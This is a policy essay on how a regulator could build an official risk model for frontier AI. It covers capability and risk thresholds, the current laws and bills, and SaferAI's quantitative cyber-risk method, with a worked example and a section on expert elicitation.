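# Official risk models for AI: regulators fix the assumptions, developers supply checkable measurements

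## What an official risk model for AI would do, and who sets the thresholds now

An official risk model is a calculation that a public body writes and maintains to decide when an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The public body sets the assumptions about which threats count, how much danger a given test result adds, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) supply measurements of their own models that outsiders can check, and the same calculation applies to all of them. If the result exceeds a limit, the company has to add safeguards, pause, or get approval before continuing. Regulators of banks, chemicals and buildings have used similar calculations for decades. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to use the full design for AI, though legislators in several places are debating parts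 of it.

### Two kinds of trigger

Any such rule needs a trigger, the condition that obliges a developer to act. A regulator can base the trigger on what an AI model can do (a capability threshold, often a test score) or on the probability or expected amount of harm (a risk threshold).

A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk threshold, because an outside tester with access to the model can rerun the test and see whether the score is the same. However, the score does not measure harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws may lead to a great deal of harm or almost none, depending on how many people want to break into systems, what they could already do without the model, and how fast defenders repair the flaws. A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm, which is what the public cares about. But at present the developer usually produces the risk estimate that is compared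 with the threshold, and that estimate depends on many judgements about attackers, targets and damage that an outsider cannot check by rerunning a test.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was the first paper to set out this trade-off in full. Its example of a risk threshold is a limit, in percentage points, on how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. Other industries have similar thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

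Those industries have advantages that AI developers lack. A flight-hour is a fixed unit of exposure, but nobody has settled on an equivalent for an AI model, which one customer may consult once and another may run as a thousand copies. Aircraft engineers can also draw on long records of part failures. Koessler and colleagues list historical data, modelling and expert judgement among the sources for estimating a probability. Historical data on AI catastrophes barely exist, so estimates of their probability have to rely almost entirely on modelling and expert judgement.

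Even so, Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. It also makes it more likely that someone acts on the estimate at all. It ties the company's conduct to society's concerns and helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. It also avoids writing today's safeguards into the rules, since a developer can meet a limit on risk by whatever means work. But they also note that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, that one general-purpose system has countless good and bad uses, and that setting any limit involves awkward value judgements. They add that a company that must stay below a set level of risk has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

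Koessler and colleagues therefore advise a company to start by defining how much risk is too much. The company should then build a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI system's abilities to actual harm, and use it to find the abilities at which risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back under. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly relies on for day-to-day decisions. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues add that while estimates stay this unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them alone.

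Compute thresholds are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anyone can measure training compute early, but it is a very rough guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

Developers have mostly taken up the capability half of this advice. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among the features they share. The public debate has meanwhile moved from what kind of threshold to use to who should set it. Koessler and colleagues had already called regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents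 involving AI agents, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the US Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits. The coalition's letter does not specify whether those standards should be based on capabilities or on risk.

### Who owns each part of the estimate

An official risk model combines features of risk thresholds and capability thresholds. It sets a limit on harm, as a risk threshold does, but the developer supplies only measurements that others can check, as with a capability threshold.

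To estimate the risk that criminals will use an AI model to shut down hospital computer systems, an analyst starts with a pathway, which is a modelled sequence of events with a particular kind of attacker, a target and the steps between them. The estimate needs a baseline risk, the chance and frequency of such attacks succeeding without the AI model. It also needs the uplift, the change that the AI model makes to some factor in the pathway, such as the attacker's chance of success. Nobody can measure uplift in real crimes before release, so the estimate uses a conversion, a rule that turns a test score into an uplift value. A harm parameter gives the damage when an attack succeeds. Somebody must also choose the level of risk to accept, and somebody must take the measurements by following an input specification, the official instructions for running, recording and checking the tests.

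| Part of the estimate | Developer-run assessment | Pure capability threshold | Official risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Developer | Unstated, implied by the choice of test | Public body |
| Baseline risk | Developer | Unstated | Public body |
| Conversion from score to uplift | Developer | Unstated | Public body |
| Harm parameter | Developer | Unstated | Public body |
| Acceptable level of risk | Developer | Implied by where the line sits | Elected government |
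| Measurements | Developer | Developer or outside tester | Developer, to an official specification, with outside checks |

The capability thresholds in the middle column still depend on assumptions about risk. Whoever decides that a score of 60 per cent calls for new safeguards and 50 per cent does not must hold some view about attackers, defences and damage, but a pure capability threshold does not record that view. If hospitals later double their defences, or criminals find a cheaper method, nobody can tell from the threshold whether it should change.

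When developers run their own assessments, they state their assumptions, but each company chooses its own. Suppose two developers' models get the same score on the same hacking test. The first developer assumes in its internal model (a risk calculation that the regulated firm builds itself) that such a score makes an attack much more likely to succeed, so it delays the release. The second assumes a slight effect and goes ahead. Both may be sincere. A regulator reading both reports cannot tell whether the products differ or only the assumptions. If the regulator sets how scores convert to uplift, the same score yields the same uplift for both companies, and any remaining difference between their results must come from the measurements, which an auditor can inspect.

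This is close to the route that Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that a public body converts the limit on risk into capability thresholds. Once it has fixed every other figure, it can work backwards from the limit to the test scores that would breach it, so a developer may experience the official model as a set of capability thresholds with reasons attached. This answers the worry about incentives fairly well, because the developer no longer picks the assumptions that could make its number small, though it still runs the tests and could run them badly. The worry about reliability is harder to answer, because having a government agency write the conversion does not make it more accurate. A trigger that takes effect automatically when the official result passes a limit also goes further than Koessler and colleagues were willing to go in 2024, when they wanted risk estimates to be one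 consideration among several. Anyone who wants the full design has to show either that the estimates have improved since then or that an imperfect common estimate is better than the arrangements it would replace.

### The technical figures and the political choice

Most inputs to an official risk model are answers to factual questions, such as how often criminals attack hospitals, or whether people with a given AI model succeed more often than people without it. These questions may be hard to answer well today, but new evidence could prove an answer wrong. The acceptable level of risk is a value judgment. Experiments can't settle whether a country should accept a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a particular disaster in return for better medicine and cheaper software.

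Koessler and colleagues split that choice into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. An agency can easily end up making the last choice as part of its technical work. If it rounds every uplift figure up to be safe, it is deciding how cautious society should be. If the legislature also set a strict limit for the same reason, the rules count the same caution twice, and nobody voted for the result. A public body would therefore do well to publish its best estimates and its safety margins as separate numbers.

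Even choosing to state the rule as a level of risk involves a moral judgment. Regulators elsewhere sometimes ask instead whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable, whether a firm uses the best available technology, or whether the people exposed have consented. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds rely most on the principle of utility, because they consider outcomes and general welfare more than process or individual liberty. A regulator can partly correct for that. For instance, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for schools, hospitals and prisons, and the US nuclear regulator has put its thresholds out to public consultation.

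Britain has not defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds for AI, according to a House of Commons committee. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this first among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The committee says the Government must decide which risks society should accept, with accountability to Parliament and advice from research institutions. This is close to the division of labour described here, in which politicians are accountable for the limit and experts supply the figures.

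The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is a technical body that could plausibly write the figures. But the committee points out that the institute is not a regulator, that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and that no statute gives it access to models before release or lets anyone act when it disagrees with a company's assessment. The UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety. The committee recommends a stated limit, access to models, independent verification, and a power to stop deployment, which are some of what an official model needs. Its summary does not call for a common calculation to connect a company's test results to the limit.

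### What the law requires in December 2026

The two best-known sets of rules for frontier AI leave most of the modelling to developers. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the act's approach. Companies design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

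Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors defend this as a response to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them work out the methods and collects what they learn. This is a serious argument against writing an official model too soon, because a public body with little evidence would have to guess at its conversions. But when every developer chooses its own pathways and thresholds, officials will struggle to compare companies, even if they can check whether each one followed its own method. Evidence gathered under different plans is also a poor basis for a common model that might come later.

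The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models gives companies more structure by setting out a process for signatories to follow in meeting the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, signatories have to compile a list of systemic risks through a specified process that considers the nature of each risk and its sources, such as what the model can do. The developer still fills in this official process. Developers also fill in the sample safety framework that METR (2025) wrote for companies to adapt, which draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. They describe how they identify risks and sort them into tiers. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

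Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows how one developer uses this freedom. It concentrates on three areas (chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity, and loss of control) and picks out specific catastrophic outcomes in each. These may well be the right ones, but Meta chooses the pathways in the table above, and another developer can choose different ones.

### The proposals in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress would shift some of this to the federal government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who sets standards and who tests.

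The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19 and, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within limits. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

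A regulator with those powers could write an official risk model and make companies use it, but the published descriptions of the bill include no requirement to do so. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency from the laboratories under strong government oversight. Maloy described the bill as bringing in outsiders to check the companies' work, which is a different task from supplying the assumptions behind it. Hashim and colleagues also criticize the timetable, under which the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once but most other measures would wait 18 months.

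Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Independent verification organisations would test the models. The government would make the final decision on each one, but a licence can rest on any kind of evidence. Unless the regulator also specified common pathways and conversions, each developer could use its own internal risk model, and the regulator would have to argue about assumptions case by case.

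The FRONTIER Act is the furthest of the three from an official model. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the original in July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would give developers duties that grow with their size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. It would also set uniform national standards for audits and for assessing catastrophic risk. The assessment standards could have grown into something like an input specification. Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on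 independent organisations for verification.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has a plan for testing frontier models that is not yet a bill. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for the models and revise them as risks change, while government and third-party testers examined the models continuously (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Systems with dangerous capabilities would face stricter review, which amounts to an official threshold based on capability.

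*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short paper that circulated in Washington in November, contains the nearest thing to a common measure of danger. It names no author or issuing body, so its political weight is hard to judge. Under its plan, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners stationed at the companies would check that the safeguards matched the levels.

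Under this proposal, public agencies would define the danger for every developer, which none of the three bills clearly requires. The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Those systems match precautions to how dangerous something is, but by themselves they don't specify how likely a disaster is or how much likelihood the public has agreed to accept. The paper also gives no rule for deciding which level a particular AI model belongs to. If the agencies used test scores alone, the scale would be a series of capability thresholds. Publishing the pathways and conversions behind each level would bring it close to an official risk model.

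The most explicit harm figures in the American debate have come from a developer, Anthropic, whose draft bill leaked to the press in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). AI safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. As reported, the limit gives an amount of harm without a probability. To apply it, an official would have to show that a particular model, with particular test results, threatened harm on that scale, and would need a pathway, a baseline and a conversion.

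## From a test score to a trigger: the calculation step by step

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published the most developed template for such a calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps that lead from a benchmark score (a result on a standard set of test tasks) to expected damage per year. The method is voluntary and sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. An agency that wanted an official risk model could borrow the structure, put in its own figures and make them binding.

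The method rests on one equation. For each pathway:

*expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attack*

The first two terms together give the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues keep them apart because an AI model might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster, and these are separate questions for an expert to answer.

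### Choosing and splitting the pathways

A pathway consists of an attacker, a target and a vector (the type of attack). For attackers, SaferAI uses a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Targets come from American and British lists of critical infrastructure. Combining the attackers, targets and vectors gives 560 possible pathways, far too many to model in detail.

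Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cut the list to nine in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favoured attacks with a long record and dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic pairings (such as a hobbyist sabotaging critical infrastructure) and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine are invoice fraud by phishing, data theft with bought passwords, the theft and sale of logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of a small power utility, sabotage of a large one, and state espionage against a weapons maker. This selection favours attacks that have happened before, which SaferAI accepts for a twelve-month forecast. The calculation treats any pathway missing from the list as zero.

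The chance of success takes the most work to estimate. The cyber study splits each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. It includes only steps whose failure would ruin the attack, then multiplies their chances of success together. In the pathway for ransomware against small firms, the attacker has a 65 per cent chance of moving through the network, 90 per cent of collecting the data, 90 per cent of keeping control of the planted software, and 80 per cent of encrypting the files. Multiplying these four gives 42 per cent, and the remaining steps lower the chance of success for the whole attack to 6.4 per cent.

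Attackers can complete some steps by more than one route. Suppose there are two independent ways into a network, with a 30 and a 40 per cent chance of success. An attacker who can try both has a 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58 per cent, chance of getting in. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is either 30 or 40 per cent, depending on which the attacker chooses.

Choosing how finely to split an attack takes judgement. A detailed breakdown gives experts narrower questions, which they find easier to answer, and shows defenders where an attack is most likely to fail. But it also leaves out routes that nobody thought to write down, and two experts answering the same narrow question may have different attacks in mind.

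### From baseline to uplift

For ransomware attacks on small firms, carried out without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate ten criminal groups of this type, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per successful attack. That comes to roughly $102 million a year. The harm per attack consists of $650,000 in recovery costs for the victim and $165,000 in ransom.

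The data behind such figures are poor because criminals do not report failed attacks and victims often keep quiet about successful ones. Two data firms found that about 30 per cent of victims pay, while a survey by the security company Sophos found 56 per cent, perhaps because it asked firms about their worst incident. Murray and colleagues chose 30 per cent, then checked whether the result was plausible. If every ransomware criminal earned about as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. A check like this can catch a tenfold error, but probably not a twofold one.

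Next, SaferAI picks the indicators, the measurements that stand in for an AI model's usefulness to criminals. It wanted tests that researchers accept, that resemble the attack steps and that leading AI models cannot yet fully solve. The team considered more than twenty candidates and kept Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws that companies paid outsiders to find. Each factor in a pathway depends on one of the two, though sometimes the match is loose. For example, no suitable test of negotiating skill existed, so the chance of extracting a ransom depends on Cybench, because results on its cryptography puzzles were thought to give some indication of how well an attacker could lock up the files.

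Indicators also go out of date quickly. The cyber study's "state of the art" dates from late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it was given. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested newer models on its own hacking suite. Claude Mythos passed 68.6 per cent of the expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Once every new AI model scores near the top of a test, its scores no longer separate them, and the official risk model needs a new indicator with a new conversion.

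To convert a benchmark score into a value for a factor, SaferAI ranks the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts estimate the factor's value if that were the hardest task an AI model could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. Joining these estimates gives a curve that converts a new AI model's score into a value for the factor without further expert work.

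However, real AI models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. The cyber study adds up these ranks, which gives 113, and credits the agent with every task up to rank 14, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the fifteenth would bring the total to 120. Counting the tasks solved would instead credit the agent with only the five easiest. Both rules are defensible, but they put the same agent at different points on the curve. An official risk model would have to fix one rule in its input specification, or developers would each pick the one that suited them.

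An agency could also measure uplift directly, by comparing how well people do on hacking tasks with and without an AI model's help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a RAND study of this type, recommends that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models provide. Such trials give better evidence than an expert's guess, but they are expensive, they cover only models that already exist, and nobody can run a realistic one on a hostile state's best hackers.

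Finally, SaferAI combines the factors. Each one is a range of plausible values, so SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from each factor's range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this up to 100,000 times. The recorded results show how likely each level of damage is, given what the experts believe. Each run takes all its uplift estimates from a single expert, so that a pessimist's figures aren't mixed with those of other experts.

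### What the nine cyber models found

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine pathways, with the largest rise in phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors in the equation contributed most to the change in every pathway, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help low-skill attackers more than high-skill ones, or the reverse.

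Estimated damage fell in the other two pathways, espionage and ransomware against large firms, probably more because of how the estimates were produced than because of any real effect on crime. Human experts supplied the uplift figures for only one pathway, small-firm ransomware. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used language models role-playing as security specialists. Their responses included the argument that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. The models also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change.

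For small-firm ransomware with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 5th and 95th percentiles were $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. For an AI model able to solve every task in both benchmarks, they were $30 million and $2.9 billion. A limit set anywhere between $30 million and $1.75 billion would fall inside both ranges, so nobody could say with confidence from these figures that even a very large jump in ability had crossed it. Human experts estimating the same pathway expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the wide ranges support that advice. The exercise is more useful for finding where experts disagree. They were much further apart on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on the chances of individual steps.

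A second published risk model covers computer worms that destroy data. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, draws on a 2025 survey of security experts and forecasters. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. In that scenario, the median estimate of total expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold. The model starts from what criminals can do with AI, so a regulator would still need a way to infer that ability from test scores.

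### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agency sets a trigger at $100 million a year in added expected damage from one kind of cyberattack. The agency has fixed the baseline and the conversions, and a developer reports a score of 70 per cent on the official test.

| | Baseline | At the measured score | Same score, lower official success figure |
|---|---|---|---|
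| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Harm per success | $2m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Expected yearly damage | $40m | $180m | $120m |
| Increase over baseline | – | $140m | $80m |
| Passes the $100m trigger? | – | Yes | No |

The last two columns use the same measurement from the developer but different official conversions, and this difference decides the outcome. The break-even point is a success chance of about 9.3 per cent. The agency only needs good reason to believe that the true chance is above or below that point, though the evidence may not support even this.

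The same exercise shows which figures are worth disputing. With the success chance at 12 per cent, the increase would still be $104 million even if the harm per attack fell back to its baseline of $2 million, so disputing the harm figure would not change whether the trigger is met. If attempts fell back to four, however, the increase would drop to $80 million.

Looking at the factors one by one would also mislead. Taken separately, the rise in attempts adds $20 million to the baseline, the rise in the chance of success adds $56 million, and the rise in harm per success adds $10 million. These sum to $86 million, which is below the trigger. The combined increase is $140 million because the factors multiply. Criminals make more attempts, a larger share of those attempts succeeds, and each success does more harm.

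An error in the baseline can raise or lower the calculated increase, depending on how the agency writes the conversion. Suppose criminals without AI actually succeed 10 per cent of the time, so the baseline is $80 million. If the official conversion gives a new value for the success chance (12 per cent), the increase shrinks to $100 million, exactly at the limit. If it gives a multiplier (2.4 times the baseline), the success chance becomes 24 per cent and the increase is $280 million. SaferAI's experts estimate new values, and under that approach an agency that rounded the baseline up to be careful would make its own trigger harder to reach.

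### When the calculation reduces to a single score

If everything in the official model is fixed except one test score, and the calculated risk never falls as that score rises, using the model is equivalent to setting a capability threshold.

Let R(s) be the calculated risk at score s, and let L be the limit. R can be an average or an upper percentile, as long as it never falls when the score rises. If a score s breaches the limit, then R(s) > L. Any higher score t has R(t) ≥ R(s), so R(t) > L and t breaches it too. The breaching scores therefore form one unbroken block at the top of the scale. If s\* is the bottom of that block, the rules "calculated risk above L" and "score above s\*" apply to the same AI models, except possibly those scoring exactly s\*, which may or may not breach the limit depending on the curve. If no score breaches the limit, neither rule ever applies.

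If attempts, success and harm in the worked example all rise in a straight line from their baseline values at a score of zero to the stated values at 70 per cent, the increase passes $100 million at a score of about 55 per cent. The agency could publish that cut-off without the equation, and developers would face the same rule. With the lower success figure, the cut-off rises to about 82 per cent.

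The proof fails if calculated risk sometimes falls as the score rises, which can happen in practice. In the cyber study, the human experts' risk estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, but the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task. With such a conversion, a developer could avoid the trigger by building a more capable AI model. An agency should require that its curves never slope downwards, unless it has real evidence that risk falls as the score rises.

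The official model becomes useful when there are several inputs. Suppose one test determines attempts per group and another determines the chance of success, with harm fixed at $2.5 million. The trigger applies when attempts multiplied by the chance of success exceeds 0.56. That means a success chance above 14 per cent at four attempts a year, 9.3 per cent at six, or 7 per cent at eight. Two separate cut-offs cannot reproduce this. A rule that required both six attempts and a 9.3 per cent chance would miss an AI model that gave criminals four attempts at 15 per cent, which adds $110 million in harm. A rule that required either one would catch a model that gave them six attempts at 5 per cent, which adds only $35 million. The agency could still publish a table of forbidden combinations, but it would need the equation to calculate them.

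A test score also doesn't account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI model. They left it out of their figures because determined attackers could get round the safeguards on even the leading models. If safeguards kept half of the 100 groups from using the dangerous abilities, the increase in the worked example would be $70 million instead of $140 million, and the developer would pass with the same test score. The factor has to multiply only the increase, because criminals locked out of the model would still attack at the baseline rate.

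Even where the rule is a single test score, the model gives the agency a stated reason for the cut-off. Whether that is worth the cost of building the model depends on how good the figures are. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, having human experts estimate one pathway took eight weeks and $10,000. That is cheap for a government, but a national model would need many pathways and repeated updates.

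### Adding up pathways and dependent steps

An AI model that adds $40 million of expected damage in each of three pathways adds $120 million in total. The law has to specify whether the $100 million trigger applies to the total, in which case the developer must act, or to each pathway separately, in which case it need not. The choice matters for cybercrime, where the harm builds up over many incidents. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large events.

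Expected damages from different pathways can be added, even when the pathways depend on one another, as long as no attack is counted twice. Double counting is an easy mistake to make. In the cyber study, the pathway for criminals who steal and sell logins includes the cost of ransomware attacks that the buyers carry out later. Adding the damages from a separate pathway for ransomware gangs who buy logins would count those attacks twice.

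No list of pathways covers everything, and Murray and colleagues do not estimate total risk. They propose scaling the limit down to match the modelled pathways' share of the damage. For instance, if those pathways accounted for a quarter of all cybercrime damage, an overall limit of $400 million would become $100 million for them. This assumes that AI raises damage by the same proportion in unmodelled attacks as in modelled ones.

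Dependence between steps within a pathway is harder to handle. If two steps each succeed half the time and are independent, both succeed a quarter of the time. But if the same skilled half of attackers succeeds at both steps, both succeed half the time. SaferAI accounts for this by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the attacker has completed the previous one.

It treats the main factors as independent of each other, though, and that assumption can determine whether the result reaches the trigger. In the worked example, suppose the agency is unsure whether there would be 2 or 10 attempts a year, averaging 6, and whether the success chance would be 4 or 20 per cent, averaging 12. If the two are unrelated, the expected increase is $140 million, as before. With the same averages, it is $220 million if high attempts go with high success. It is $60 million, below the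 trigger, if high attempts go with low success.

A critic raised this problem in the comments on SaferAI's summary. A very profitable attack may attract many more attempts, which makes the simple product too low, but victims who are losing a lot of money will spend more on defence, which makes it too high. SaferAI agreed, but replied that modelling these links would mean asking experts for even more numbers, which they might estimate badly. Its models also hold defences constant while attackers improve. This is a serious weakness in an official model, because nobody knows whether the result is too high or too low, and a margin for caution only helps if it adjusts the result in the right direction.

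### The mean or an upper percentile

A simulation produces thousands of damage estimates, which have to be reduced to one number to set the trigger. The mean is a natural choice because the limit is on expected damage and means can be added across pathways, but a few very large values can dominate it. When human experts estimated small-firm ransomware, the mean damage with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. In such a case, a trigger based on the mean would depend mostly on the size of the worst cases, which experts find hardest to judge.

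The most likely value has the opposite fault, because it can make it look as if AI has changed nothing. In the simulated experts' results for late-2025 AI, it was about $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline from simple multiplication, even though the 95th percentile was $1.75 billion. The $103 million and $102 million figures come from different calculations.

A cautious agency could use the 95th percentile, so that a developer must act unless the experts are fairly sure that expected damage is below the limit. The agency would have to compute the increase within each draw of the simulation and then take the percentile, since subtracting one 95th percentile from another does not give the 95th percentile of the difference. It should also account for this added caution when it sets any separate safety factor.

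SaferAI's simulation covers uncertainty about the average yearly damage but leaves out random variation from year to year. A 95th percentile of $1.75 billion therefore means a 5 per cent chance that the yearly average exceeds $1.75 billion, not a 5 per cent chance that the damage in a particular year does. A government worried about one terrible year needs a different estimate, such as the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more. In GovAI's worm survey, the median estimate of that chance roughly tripled when respondents assumed that the dangerous ability was widely available.

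Using an upper percentile also exposes developers to the agency's uncertainty. When a company runs its own risk assessment, it can lower the upper-percentile estimate by collecting better evidence. Under an official model, most of the uncertainty comes from the agency's figures for attackers, conversions and harm. A developer could measure its AI model perfectly and still breach the limit because the agency's range for the number of criminal groups was too wide.

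## Setting uplift and harm figures by expert elicitation

An agency that writes an official risk model needs figures that nobody has measured, such as how much more often criminals succeed when their AI model can solve a given hacking task. It would have to ask experts for most of these figures. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect and combine their probability estimates. The choice of procedure can change the official figure enough to decide whether a developer passes.

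### Why data alone cannot fix the figures

The worst events are too rare for us to estimate their probability usefully by counting them. If a kind of event has not happened in *n* years, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. Fifty years without a human-caused epidemic would therefore show only that the yearly risk is below about 6 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.3 per cent, the median estimate in a study described below, would take about a thousand years without such an epidemic.

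Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but the statistics are hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues point out that AI ability and attack trends are both changing so fast that analysts struggle to trace a rise in attacks to any one level of ability. The records also don't cover future AI models, yet a conversion has to give an uplift for scores that no AI model has reached, so that the trigger is ready when one does. Data can supply many baselines and rule out some wild estimates, but experts have to estimate the remaining figures.

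### Three procedures

SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert reads the same background material and then works alone. For every figure, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies in that range. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates and leads a discussion of the largest disagreements, to clear up misread questions and share evidence. The experts do not have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these second estimates, usually with equal weights.

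Since the experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to put their ranges on a common scale. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 per cent, and they are 60 per cent confident that the true value is between 6 and 16 per cent. A simple way to get a 90 per cent range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 4 to 19 per cent.

The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke at Delft University of Technology, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts first answer seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows and they do not. For each one they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the scale into four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. If the actual shares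 are *s* and the ideal shares are *p*, the analyst calculates

*D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)*

for *N* questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated and still say almost nothing. The weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

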